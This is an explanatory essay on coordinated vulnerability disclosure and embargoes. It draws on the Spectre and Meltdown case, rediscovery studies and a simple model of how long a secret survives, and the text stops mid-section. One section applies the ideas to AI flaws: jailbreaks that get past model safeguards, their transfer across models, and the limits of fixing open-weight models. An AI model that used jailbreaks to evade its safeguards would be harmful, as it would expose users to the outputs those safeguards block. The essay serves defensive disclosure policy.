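# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and embargoes for AI safety findings

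## What is coordinated disclosure, and what does an embargo hold back?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it, agreeing on timing, and then publishing. The period between the report and publication is usually an embargo, which has an agreed or announced end and during which only named parties know the details. Security researchers and software companies settled on this arrangement after decades of argument, because publicizing a flaw helps users protect themselves but also helps attackers exploit it. Researchers who find ways around the safeguards of AI models now face the same trade-off, and whether CVD works for them depends on what it was designed to do.

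### An ordinary case

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, published in the United States by INCITS as *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019), defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions in a product that violates a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The cause is usually a programmer's mistake, such as trusting input that the program should have checked. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

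Exploits matter so much because they are so easy to copy. Schneier (2001), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, observed that once one capable person writes an exploit, people who don't understand the flaw can use it to break into computers. He wrote that the danger then increases by orders of magnitude. A patch reduces the danger but never eliminates it, because many machines go without the patch for months or for good. The time between a fix becoming available and users installing it is called the patch gap.

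In a typical hypothetical case, a researcher notices that a popular document viewer crashes when she opens a certain malformed file. She works out that a carefully built file would make the computer run commands of her choosing. The researcher, called the finder, writes to the company that makes the viewer, called the vendor. She describes the affected version, the file that triggers the fault, and what an attacker could do with it.

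The case then follows the phases in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has brokered such cases since 1988. The vendor's security staff try to reproduce the crash. Some reports fail at this point because they leave out too much or describe a flaw the vendor already knows. This one passes, so the staff rank it against everything else in the queue, and engineers write and test a patch. The finder checks that the patch fixes the flaw. Meanwhile, she and the vendor agree on a publication date. She may also have set a disclosure deadline, commonly 90 days, when she will publish her findings. A strict deadline applies whether or not a fix exists. On the agreed date, the vendor releases the patch with an advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw and how serious it is, and the finder publishes her own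 account. Deployers, meaning anyone who has to install the patch, may or may not then do so.

A third-party coordinator such as CERT/CC can help when a vendor never answers the researcher's emails, or when the flaw is in an image-decoding component that forty companies have built into their products. It can find the right contacts, confirm the report independently, keep the vendors moving at roughly the same pace and publish its own advisory. Coordinated disclosure of a flaw that several vendors must fix is called multi-party disclosure, and it is much harder than working with one vendor. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, his testimony to a US Senate committee as CERT/CC's technical manager for vulnerability analysis, Manion (2018) called the case of one researcher and one vendor "largely a solved problem" and the multi-party case unsolved.

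### Publish, keep quiet, or coordinate

In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws quietly told only the vendor. CERT/CC opened in 1988 in reaction to the first major virus outbreak on the internet, according to O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process*. Researchers sent it their discoveries, and its staff verified them, alerted the vendors, and published once a fix was available. A vendor could therefore prevent publication by never fixing the flaw. Schneier recalled vendors threatening researchers, smearing those who went public, and leaving many flaws unfixed for years. Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could post a vulnerability, started in 1993 because people thought CERT/CC was doing the job badly, by one account, *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* on the security blog flyingpenguin.

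The case for publishing everything at once, which its supporters called full disclosure, rests on how vendors behave. Publicity gives them a reason to hurry. And they need the details thrust at them, Schneier argued, because a vendor can deny a vague report and wave away a precise one as theoretical, while working demonstration code leaves no room for either. His example was Intel's HDCP video encryption. The researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in it but withheld his results for fear of prosecution under US copyright law, and Intel maintained that the system was secure. Customers had to pick whom to believe. There is also the matter of who knew first. Full disclosure looks reckless if the finder is the only person in the world with the secret, but attackers have sometimes passed a flaw around for months or years before the vendor heard of it. (Independent discovery of the same flaw by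 someone else while it is still private is what security people call rediscovery.)

The case for never publishing is that attackers may not find a flaw that nobody talks about. Evidence on this is poor because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* acknowledges, successful secrets leave no data. Schneier conceded that secrecy would work well enough if vendors fixed flaws promptly without outside pressure, but he didn't believe that they did.

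*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) offers the best evidence against full disclosure, though it stops short of recommending silence. Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center and was writing after a year of damaging worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda all used vulnerabilities for which researchers had published step-by-step attack instructions, and some even reused the published code and file names. Vendors had released patches beforehand, in some cases a year beforehand, but few users had installed them. This is a serious problem for the full-disclosure argument. Publicity may well have made vendors write patches, but it didn't make users apply them, and in the meantime the worm writers had the instructions. Culp added that administrators don't need those instructions, since they can install a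 patch without knowing how the attack works.

Culp and Schneier disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests. Culp wanted finders to work with the vendor and, once a patch was ready, to publish what the flaw affects and how users can protect themselves. Schneier also wanted the vendor to get a few weeks' notice, and he thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He made an exception for critical systems that nobody can easily fix, such as air traffic control. They disagreed about whether the finder's publication date should hold when the vendor is late and whether the publication should include demonstration code, and people still argue about both.

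Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it, but sets a deadline so that the vendor can't delay indefinitely. Manion argued that telling the public about a flaw without offering a defence gives attackers the advantage. CERT/CC issued a disclosure policy in 2000, and by late 2001 it was giving vendors 45 days, though Schneier complained that its paying subscribers heard immediately. Microsoft was proposing 30 days. For a while people called this approach "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC came to prefer "coordinated" because, as it explains in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, "responsible" is vague and starts arguments about who is good and who is bad.

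Two international standards followed. The first edition of ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2013), covered how a vendor investigates a report and produces a fix. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes remedies. ISO reconfirmed its current edition, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), in 2024. Neither standard imposes one timetable. ISO/IEC 29147's drafters thought no single fixed process could suit every case, but they gave the embargo period its own clause. Lawmakers then made parts of the practice compulsory. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, list US civilian agencies, medical device makers and, under two EU laws, operators of critical infrastructure and software manufacturers among those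 who must now have a disclosure process.

### What an embargo holds back

CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines an embargo as an informal agreement among the participants in a case not to publish until a future time. The agreement must set an exact date and time. It should last between a few days and a few months, and the participants may not extend it indefinitely, either by repeatedly renewing it or by choosing a date far in the future. It should also include only as many people as are needed to deal with the problem. Length and size are limited because an embargo is more likely to fail the longer it runs and the more people it includes.

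An embargo is better thought of as partial disclosure than as plain secrecy. It temporarily limits who knows about a finding and how much they know.

An embargo limits who knows about a flaw. Manion said that notification usually follows the supply chain. The makers of the flawed component hear first because they can change it. For Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors, the makers were Intel, AMD and Arm. Companies that build products on the component hear next. Coordinators rarely also tell major service providers or the operators of critical infrastructure. New parties can join an embargo if they accept its terms, and telling them does not count as publication. Coordinators sometimes wait until shortly before the embargo ends to tell a vendor because that vendor has a policy of publishing quickly.

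Cases also differ in how much detail is public. The public may know nothing, know only that a flaw exists, or have a description with advice on how to avoid the danger. In what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, users learn enough to protect themselves, while the finder withholds the demonstration code and other technical details to slow attackers down until users have the fix. A finder can therefore publish a warning and still keep most of the finding under embargo. Demonstration code is the part most worth withholding. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* states that "Exploits are information about vulnerabilities too", so an embargo on a vulnerability also covers exploits for it.

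Last, an embargo sets an end date. From that date, anyone in the group may publish, but nobody has to. A disclosure deadline is different because a finder who announces one has promised to publish. A leak or a rediscovery can end an embargo early. If attackers are already using the flaw, CERT/CC regards that as a strong reason to publish sooner.

Three other kinds of withholding resemble an embargo but work differently. The first is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing information, often with no end date. Breaking an NDA can bring legal penalties, whereas a participant can leave an embargo at any time, though others may not invite them to the next one. Some arrangements are harder to classify, such as bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. CERT/CC notes that many of them have the structure of an NDA. Calling such a contract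 an embargo is misleading if it has no end date, because the date makes the secrecy tolerable to outsiders.

An embargo differs from both classification and the staged release of a product. State officials impose classification under law, the people bound by it don't negotiate the terms as equals, and any declassification date is usually years away. In a staged release, a company gives access to wider and wider groups of customers, and it can stop at any stage because it owns the product. A vendor doesn't have that control over a flaw, since someone else can find it and publish it at any time.

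### When delay helps

Schneier made the argument for delay fairly precise with a graph of the danger from a flaw over time, starting when someone discovers it. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure, and the goal of any disclosure policy is to make that area small.

In an invented example, a flaw poses 1 unit of danger a week while only the finder and the vendor know about it, and 10 units a week once it is public but unpatched. The danger after the patch is assumed to be the same whatever the finder does. If she publishes at once and the embarrassed vendor patches the flaw in 4 weeks, the total danger before the patch is 40 units. If she keeps quiet and the vendor takes 8 weeks, the total is 8 units. Delaying publication is much safer in this example, even though it doubles the time the vendor takes.

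But this result depends on the vendor writing a patch and on attackers not knowing about the flaw in the meantime. If the vendor never writes the patch, the harm from staying quiet reaches 40 units in week 40 and keeps growing, which was the complaint against the old CERT/CC system. If attackers found the flaw before she did and are already using it at the full rate, 8 weeks of silence lead to 80 units of harm. If the secret leaks after 3 weeks and the patch still needs the other 5, the total is 53, which is worse than publishing on the first day.

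So delay helps when five things are true:

1. Someone can fix the flaw. The time an embargo buys is worth nothing unless somebody can use it.
2. The fix takes bounded time. Otherwise the participants have no basis for choosing a date, and a small weekly danger adds up to a large one.
3. The fix reaches the people exposed. A patch that sits on the vendor's website protects nobody, as the worms of 2001 made clear.
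4. The secret holds until then. Leaks, rediscovery and prior knowledge among attackers all count against this.
5. Publication afterwards is worth more to defenders and science than to attackers.

The fifth condition, which is easy to overlook, is the reason to end the delay that the first four justify. It usually holds for ordinary software, because publishing the details shows users why they should install the patch, lets outsiders test whether it works, and teaches other programmers to avoid the same mistake. If the details would keep helping attackers long after the fix, the condition fails. Setting a publication date then makes no sense, and the proposal should openly be to keep those details secret permanently.

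An easy case, where a short embargo is plainly right, meets all five. Suppose a finder discovers that a malformed picture can take over a messaging app on phones. The vendor has engineers who know the code and can fix this kind of bug in days or weeks. App stores then deliver the new version to most customers quickly. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) contrasts them with traditional software, where the patch gap is wider. Only the finder and one company need to keep the secret, and not for long. Once most phones have the update, the published details are of little use to an attacker but can help others who write code for handling pictures.

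Suppose thousands of office buildings use an electronic door controller whose software cannot be rewritten. CERT/CC warns that a flaw in this kind of device may require physical replacement, which won't happen quickly and may not happen at all. The vendor can correct next year's model, but the controllers already installed can't be patched and will stay vulnerable until building owners replace them. The flaw would have to stay secret for perhaps fifteen years, and during that time anyone who bought a second-hand unit could rediscover it.

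Even so, a few weeks of embargo could help by giving the vendor time to trace its customers and work out a stopgap, such as taking the controllers off the internet. After that, waiting longer gains very little, and the finder still has to choose between limited disclosure, telling owners to apply the stopgap but withholding the technique, and full publication, which would give burglars a usable attack for as long as the hardware lasts. The better choice depends on how much harm the attack could do and how likely burglars are to work it out unaided.

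### The terms AI brings in

CERT/CC ran into trouble with condition 1 in machine learning some years ago. It had issued a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent. Classifiers are programs that sort inputs into categories, and gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft inputs that make any such classifier give the wrong answer. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent do not control the products that use it and nobody had a list of those products.

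Cattell and colleagues point out that a software vulnerability also generally has a clear remedy, whereas a problem in a model may require retraining the model, redesigning it or changing what it is for. People expect a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad output may not be a reportable problem. Partly for this reason, people who work on reporting AI problems tend to use the wider word "flaw". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use it for any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system.

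The AI flaw most like a software vulnerability is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Jailbreaks also tend to transfer, meaning that a jailbreak found on one model often works on others, so the finder may have several vendors to tell. Longpre and colleagues found that companies don't by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to contact each company. They also found that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead of being reported to the companies. One common defence against jailbreaks is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests or outputs.

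What a vendor can do about a jailbreak depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so a change the provider makes applies to every user at once, as with the messaging app but faster. Most consumer models work this way. But as Cattell and colleagues point out, users can't see which version they are talking to, and outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem after a fix. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and keep the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall or alter the copies people already have, so it is in much the same position as the maker of the door controller.

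## What happened in the Spectre and Meltdown embargo?

In 2017, processor makers were in much the same position as the door-controller maker, except that the faulty part was in nearly every computer in use. Spectre and Meltdown came from the design of the chips, so no patch could remove them completely. The companies that knew about the flaws kept them secret for seven months, but the news came out six days before the agreed disclosure date. Congress then asked the companies to explain in writing whom they had told and why, so outsiders can examine this embargo in unusual detail.

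### How the chips leaked

Reading from main memory takes a processor hundreds of clock cycles. To avoid waiting, modern chips predict what a program will do next and start on it, then discard the results if the prediction was wrong. This is called speculative execution. Paul Kocher, one of the researchers who discovered Spectre, explained its weakness at a 2018 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*. Even after the chip discards the results, the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can make the chip read a secret value speculatively and then use that value as the address of a second read. A one-byte secret has 256 possible values, each leading to a different address. The attacker then times a read at each address, and the fast one reveals the secret because its data is already in the cache. Horn (2018), a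 researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in its own and other companies' products, used this method to read about 2,000 bytes a second from the protected memory of a Linux machine.

Nobody could fix this alone, because the chips were working as designed. Chip makers could change the microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, but Manion told the Senate that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed hardware. Operating system makers had to separate the kernel, the core of the system, more strictly from ordinary programs. Browser makers had to act because a malicious website could attack its visitors' computers. The danger was greatest for cloud providers, which rent out shares of one physical machine to many customers as "virtual machines". Google reported in *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) that an attacker on one virtual machine could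 read the memory of another on the same hardware. The attack had three variants, two known as Spectre and one as Meltdown, and each needed its own defence.

### From June to January

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, so the deadline would have been 30 August. Intel (2018) told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in a letter that Google extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies, because they needed time to coordinate their fixes. AMD told the committee that Google had moved the date first to 3 January and then to 9 January, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* (2018). With the 9 January deadline, the embargo would have lasted 222 days, about two and a half times the usual limit.

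Other people who had to write fixes learned about the flaws in stages. Most of the dates below come from a conference panel of engineers from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, which TechTarget covered in *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018).

- In mid-July, 45 days after the report, Google's own incident response team heard about the flaws. The chip makers had assumed that Horn had already told his colleagues.
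- On 25 October, some developers of the Linux kernel heard rumours. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the lead developers, said in a talk covered by eWeek that they heard even that much only because another large operating system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them.
- In late October, Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working attack on browsers. The work on fixes had left browsers out until then.
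- In early November, the chip makers, the researchers and a small group of affected vendors met face to face.
- At the end of November, Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, got official notice.

The July delay was a mistake that an early email between the chip makers and Google's security staff would have prevented. The gap on browsers was more serious, because almost five months of the embargo passed before anyone was working on one of the main ways an attacker could reach ordinary users.

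### How the secret came out

Linux is open source, so its developers propose and discuss changes in public. The Linux patch for Meltdown substantially changed how the kernel isolates its memory, but the developers couldn't publicly explain why they wanted the change. Manion dated the first public information about the flaws to November 2017. In *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*, Willison quotes an outside observer who wrote that the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

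An AMD engineer posted a message about the patches to the Linux kernel mailing list. TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown* quoted Jake Williams, the founder of a security consultancy, as saying that "AMD basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities". He thought the wording was either intentional or unbelievably careless.

The technology news site The Register published its story on 2 January 2018. That evening, in a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter titled *Intel CPU design flaw forces Linux and Windows kernel redesign* (2018), readers shared an estimate that the patches would slow Intel's processors by 5 to 30 percent. They had also noticed that someone had removed text from the explanatory notes on the Linux patches. On Twitter, one researcher posted an oddity, another confirmed it, and by Wednesday 3 January demonstration code was circulating.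 Google published that day, citing the press reports and growing speculation. According to AMD, Google had originally extended the deadline to that same date.

Outsiders worked out much of the secret from the patches. A confidentiality agreement can't do much to prevent that, because Linux developers can't distribute a fix without showing it. An embargo on a flaw in open-source software therefore starts to weaken when the first patch appears, whatever end date the participants agreed on. The AMD message was a different kind of failure, since it came from a company that had known since June, but keeping the group small didn't prevent either one.

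### The other discoverers

Horn was the first to report the flaws, but Kocher found Spectre independently. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria and at the company Cyberus Technology also found Meltdown independently, as Fortune (2018) reported. The Graz team finished a working attack on 3 December 2017 and emailed Intel immediately. Michael Schwarz, a member of the team, waited nine days for an answer, according to a Verge article excerpted in Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018). Intel thanked him, said it already knew, and told him the exact day he could talk about it. Intel also told the team that theirs was the fourth report of this new kind of attack within a few months, according to a Wired story quoted by Gruber (2018).

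Kocher called this "a crazy coincidence". Fogh, who had been working towards finding the same flaws, disagreed in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). He argued that years of published research on processor security had made the flaws likely to be found. The evidence favours Fogh, because Horn's attack relied on earlier published experiments, and Manion noted that researchers had discussed these problems as far back as 1995.

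If Fogh is right, the four reports to Intel roughly indicate how many other people could have found the flaws and told nobody. Intel wrote that it had seen no indication of malicious use, but on their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers answered the question of whether anyone had abused the flaws with "We don't know". The embargo held because every discoverer who came forward agreed to wait. Each new report was also a sign that the secret was getting harder to keep, but the companies kept the January date.

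### Who was inside, and who chose

Project Zero set the disclosure date, and the chip makers decided who could be told before then. Matt Linton of Google's response team said on the panel that the chip makers "owned the embargo". According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, Google told Congress that it left the question of informing governments to the vendors and that it doesn't analyse the risks from other companies' flaws. Arm replied that it couldn't repair the chips because it licenses designs and doesn't make them. In practice, Intel made many of the choices, and nobody was responsible for checking who was missing from the full list of those informed.

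A core group developed the fixes first. Intel then told certain customers, including computer manufacturers and cloud providers, as much as they needed to install those fixes. These customers had to agree to keep the information confidential until 9 January. Microsoft (2018) wrote that it had learned of the flaws under a nondisclosure agreement, so at least part of the arrangement was legally an NDA, with an end date like an embargo's.

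Intel's test for admitting a company to the embargo was whether it could help protect users. By that test, the Linux developers should have been included from the start, since someone had to rewrite the Linux kernel, but in October they heard only rumours. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat said he had to be "very vocal" to bring in other commercial Linux companies, even though those companies helped develop the fixes.

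The people inside the embargo also had trouble talking to one another. Early on, each company dealt separately with the chip makers, an arrangement coordinators call hub-and-spoke, and Robinson said the chip makers didn't like to share information. Linton recalled that before the November meeting, "we were all afraid to talk to one another." After the meeting, Paul Turner, a Google engineer, explained his own software defence to Microsoft and other vendors. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a CERT/CC slide deck (Tyzenhaus, 2018), quotes Microsoft telling Congress that a case this complicated can require a "shared-bus" model, with group calls, meetings and private mailing lists.

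None of the seven companies that the House committee questioned told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government team that issues national cybersecurity warnings, about the flaws before 3 January, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Both teams learned of them from the public disclosure. Intel wrote that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but that the flaws leaked first. CERT first told people to replace their processors, then revised this to installing patches, as techyes reported.

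The Senate Commerce Committee (2018), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote to companies that a handful of Chinese customers had received notice while the US government had not, and asked whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws in the meantime. MeriTalk reported that the committee's chairman, John Thune, named Huawei as one of those customers at the Senate hearing in July. Intel's test explains the choice without favouritism, because a large computer manufacturer can install a fix for its customers and a government warning centre can't. The senators presented no evidence that anyone in China had misused the information, but their worry was reasonable because Intel couldn't control what happened to it after handing it over.

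### The case for leaving people out

Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported that the House committee also asked why health care, manufacturing and energy companies had not been told about the flaws during the embargo. Intel answered that the risk to most industrial control systems was low, because an attacker has to run code on the target machine and most of these systems don't run outside programs. It also said that telling their operators early would have made a leak more likely without producing the fixes any sooner.

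The first answer is fairly strong for a controller in a power station, but it doesn't work for a company like DigitalOcean. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Raise Questions About Disclosure of CPU Flaws* reports that DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, had no warning and complained about the embargo. Cloud providers run strangers' programs side by side, and Manion considered such systems to be at the greatest risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already patching their data centres that week, while DigitalOcean, whose customers faced the same attack, had only just learned of it from the news.

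Intel's second answer is true of writing fixes but leaves out the work of installing them. Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, made this point in a letter to CERT/CC on 17 July 2018. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes their letter as saying that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk. Manion had already told the Senate that operators of safety-critical systems shouldn't install these updates without significant testing. They could hardly begin testing before they knew the updates existed.

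Whether to tell governments in advance was a harder question. Companies told Manion's organisation and others that informing one government early would be unfair to the rest, and governments can be both customers and regulators. Manion didn't have a full answer. He suggested a more formal network of national coordinators and doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case. Microsoft's programme gave qualified governments notice five days before publication, but Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days early, before that notice was due.

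### Did the embargo work?

The embargo achieved its main aim of having fixes ready before the flaws became public. After the disclosure, Microsoft said that 41 of the 45 versions of Windows it then supported already had fixes, according to Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*. Patches for Linux and Apple's desktop system were also available, and the largest cloud providers had protected many customers at once. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, found it "honestly shocking" that the secret had lasted more than six months with thousands of people working on it. If Horn had published in June, attackers would have had a description of the flaws while all of those systems were still vulnerable. Manion, whose own organisation had not been told about the flaws in advance, still judged the process "reasonably successful".

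The ready patches are stronger evidence that the embargo worked than the absence of known attacks. Nobody could rule out that an intelligence agency had secretly used the flaws, and criminals may have had little reason to use Spectre because it was harder to exploit than many ordinary flaws.

Many of those patches had problems, though. Manion gave the Senate a partial list:

- Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable.
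- Some Windows updates stopped certain AMD machines from starting.
- The first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer. Meltdown itself only let an attacker read.
- Other updates caused trouble on Dell and Lenovo machines and broke a program for connecting to private networks.

Kocher blamed the faults on the rush, which had left little time for testing. The early leak hurt some teams. An engineer named Puranik told All About Circuits that many people were still testing because they thought they had until 9 January. But losing six days can't explain faults in the work of Intel and Microsoft, which had both known about the flaws for months. Manion also blamed the complexity of the flaws, which seems right because chips and operating systems interact in ways even their makers find hard to predict.

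Wider testing might have caught some of the faults, particularly those that appeared only on certain manufacturers' machines, but it wouldn't have caught all of them. Microsoft told several antivirus makers about the flaws in advance so they could avoid conflicts, but its updates still stopped some antivirus programs from working.

Manion argued that the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. He would have told more vendors and at least the US government, and he accepted that this meant a greater chance of early disclosure and a shorter embargo. As evidence, he said that over 30 years and tens of thousands of CERT/CC cases, he knew of a few leaks from organisations that CERT/CC had notified, and of none from US-CERT or its sister teams. Most of those cases were much smaller than Spectre, so we can't tell from them whether a wider group would have kept this one secret. But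 thousands of people already knew. Adding CERT/CC and some smaller cloud providers in December, once there were fixes to test, would have increased that number only slightly and spared those outside the embargo most of the surprise. The case for telling them in June is much weaker, because they would have had nothing to install.

A longer embargo wouldn't have solved the underlying problem either, since Kocher estimated that manufacturers might go on making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years. The companies could wait until partial defences were ready, but after that they had little reason to keep waiting.

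### What changed afterwards

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, published the best-known guidance on such cases in June 2017, the same month Intel began work on Horn's report, so the guidance was not a result of this case. Manion co-chaired the FIRST group that wrote it, in collaboration with a process run by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. He told the Senate that existing guidance already allowed for informing governments sooner. Intel's letter listed the standards it had followed, including ISO/IEC 29147 and CERT/CC's own guide, but cited FIRST only for its system for scoring the severity of flaws. The available guidance left room for judgement, which the companies used to keep the group of those informed small.

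At the congressional hearing on 11 July 2018, Thune stressed voluntary, industry-led partnerships, according to Wiley Connect's *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk*. Legal duties to notify governments came later and separately. Intel promised redesigned chips and offered outside researchers up to $250,000 for reporting similar flaws, as GeekWire reported. It also began working with a policy centre on coordinated disclosure, according to Plonk's *Furthering Intel's Security First Pledge with Cybersecurity Public Policy*.

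Drawing on the embargo, Tyzenhaus of CERT/CC proposed replacing hub-and-spoke communication with a private shared space where a coordinator invites vendors and everyone can follow the discussion, including what was said before they joined. She also pointed to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, whose signatories promised to work together on disclosing vulnerabilities. Of the seven companies the House had questioned, only Arm and Microsoft appeared on her list of signatories.

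Researchers had published three more variants by July 2018, which soon gave the new arrangements some use. Robinson said the relationships built during the embargo made these variants easier to handle, and he compared the change to "dusk and dawn" rather than night and day. The improvement mostly helped companies that had already been part of the embargo. A small cloud provider with no contacts at Intel still depended on someone remembering to notify it.

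## How long should an embargo last?

The companies in the Spectre embargo kept their January disclosure date even as more people found the flaws and reported them to Intel. To judge whether that was wise, they needed to know how likely outsiders were to find the flaws in any given month and how likely each informed company was to leak them, but they had no good figures for either. A simple model shows how these risks grow with time, and two studies from the same year give rough estimates of the rediscovery rate. It is harder to work out how vendors behave when they face a publication date.

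### How long a secret survives

Suppose outsiders rediscover a flaw at a steady rate r, and each of the n parties inside the embargo leaks it at a steady rate m. If all these events are independent, the rates simply add, and the chance that the flaw is still secret after a time T is

exp(−(r + nm)T)

where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The same formula describes radioactive decay. A secret that has lasted until today runs the same risk tomorrow as it did on the first day.

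An assumed 15% yearly chance of rediscovery, considered alone, corresponds to an r of about 0.16 a year, because exp(−0.16) is about 0.85. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within 90 days is about 4%. If the 15% figure is right, a finder who deals with one competent vendor can wait three months without much worry.

Good measurements of m don't seem to exist. Manion could recall only a few leaks in tens of thousands of cases, which suggests that m is small. If each party has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any month, a secret shared by 10 parties for 3 months has about a 97% chance of not leaking. With 100 parties and 7 months, roughly the length of the Spectre embargo, the chance is about 50%. Including the 15% rediscovery rate lowers the chances of the secret staying secret to about 93% and 45%.

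Leak risk depends on the number of parties (n) multiplied by the length of the embargo (T), so a coordinator can offset an increase in one by reducing the other. Adding an eleventh party to a ten-party, 90-day embargo raises the risk as much as extending the embargo by nine days. Manion wanted the Spectre embargo to include more parties and be shorter.

The assumption of independence is wrong, though. Leaks often have a common cause, as when the public Linux patch for Meltdown undermined everyone else's secrecy at once. Rediscoveries also cluster because researchers read the same papers and look in the same places, as Fogh argued about Spectre. An extreme case is when people use the same AI model to search the same code.

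The rates aren't steady either. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and the easy ones are found early, so a flaw that has stayed secret for a year is probably a hard one. Rediscovery also doesn't always end an embargo, because an honest finder such as the Graz team may agree to wait. The formula counts that the same as discovery by a criminal. The formula is more useful for comparing two plans than for predicting how either will turn out.

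### What the rediscovery studies measured

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerability records from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Nearly all the flaws were high or critical severity. Of the total, 340 (12.7%) had at least two separate discoverers. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on only 2 flaws out of 57.

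An earlier version of the study estimated 15 to 20% a year for the browsers and Android, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers then removed some of the Chrome duplicates after noticing that they came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research institute RAND, got a much lower number from a very different source. It used rarely accessible records from a group that finds flaws and keeps them secret to use them. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. CyberScoop reported that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years.

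The two studies disagree partly because they counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to vendors, in popular software where many people look for flaws, some of them for pay. Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public, so they couldn't have known if another secretive group had found the same flaw and kept it to itself. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that Ablon and Bogart's dataset is small and may be unusual.

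Both numbers are probably too low for someone planning an embargo, who needs to know whether anyone hostile has the flaw. Attackers who rediscover a flaw don't report it, and even some rediscoveries by honest researchers go unrecorded. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a notorious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them. The estimate from Herr and colleagues is the better guide, because embargoes mostly concern software that many people are searching for flaws at once, but it is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

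The data also don't fit a steady rate very well. At 5.7% a year, outsiders would have found about 56% of the RAND flaws in 14 years, but they found 40%. The Chrome records fit even less well. About 10.2% of the flaws had a second reporter within a year. At a steady rate, about 0.9% would have had one within the first month, but 6.9% did.

One reason is surely that people find the easy flaws first. The other is that people have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has published a fix, so late rediscoveries are missing from the data. It's hard to tell how much each contributes.

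On the Chrome figures, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 removes at most a third of the rediscovery risk, because most of the people who are going to find the flaw have found it by day 30. If rediscovery happened at a steady rate, the same cut would remove about two thirds. A shorter deadline reduces the risk in the early weeks only if it gets the fix written sooner.

### Does a deadline make vendors hurry?

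Rediscovery alone is a weak reason to publish an unfixed flaw, because publishing reveals it to attackers who didn't already know about it. The case for a strict deadline rests mostly on the old full-disclosure argument that vendors work faster under the threat of publication.

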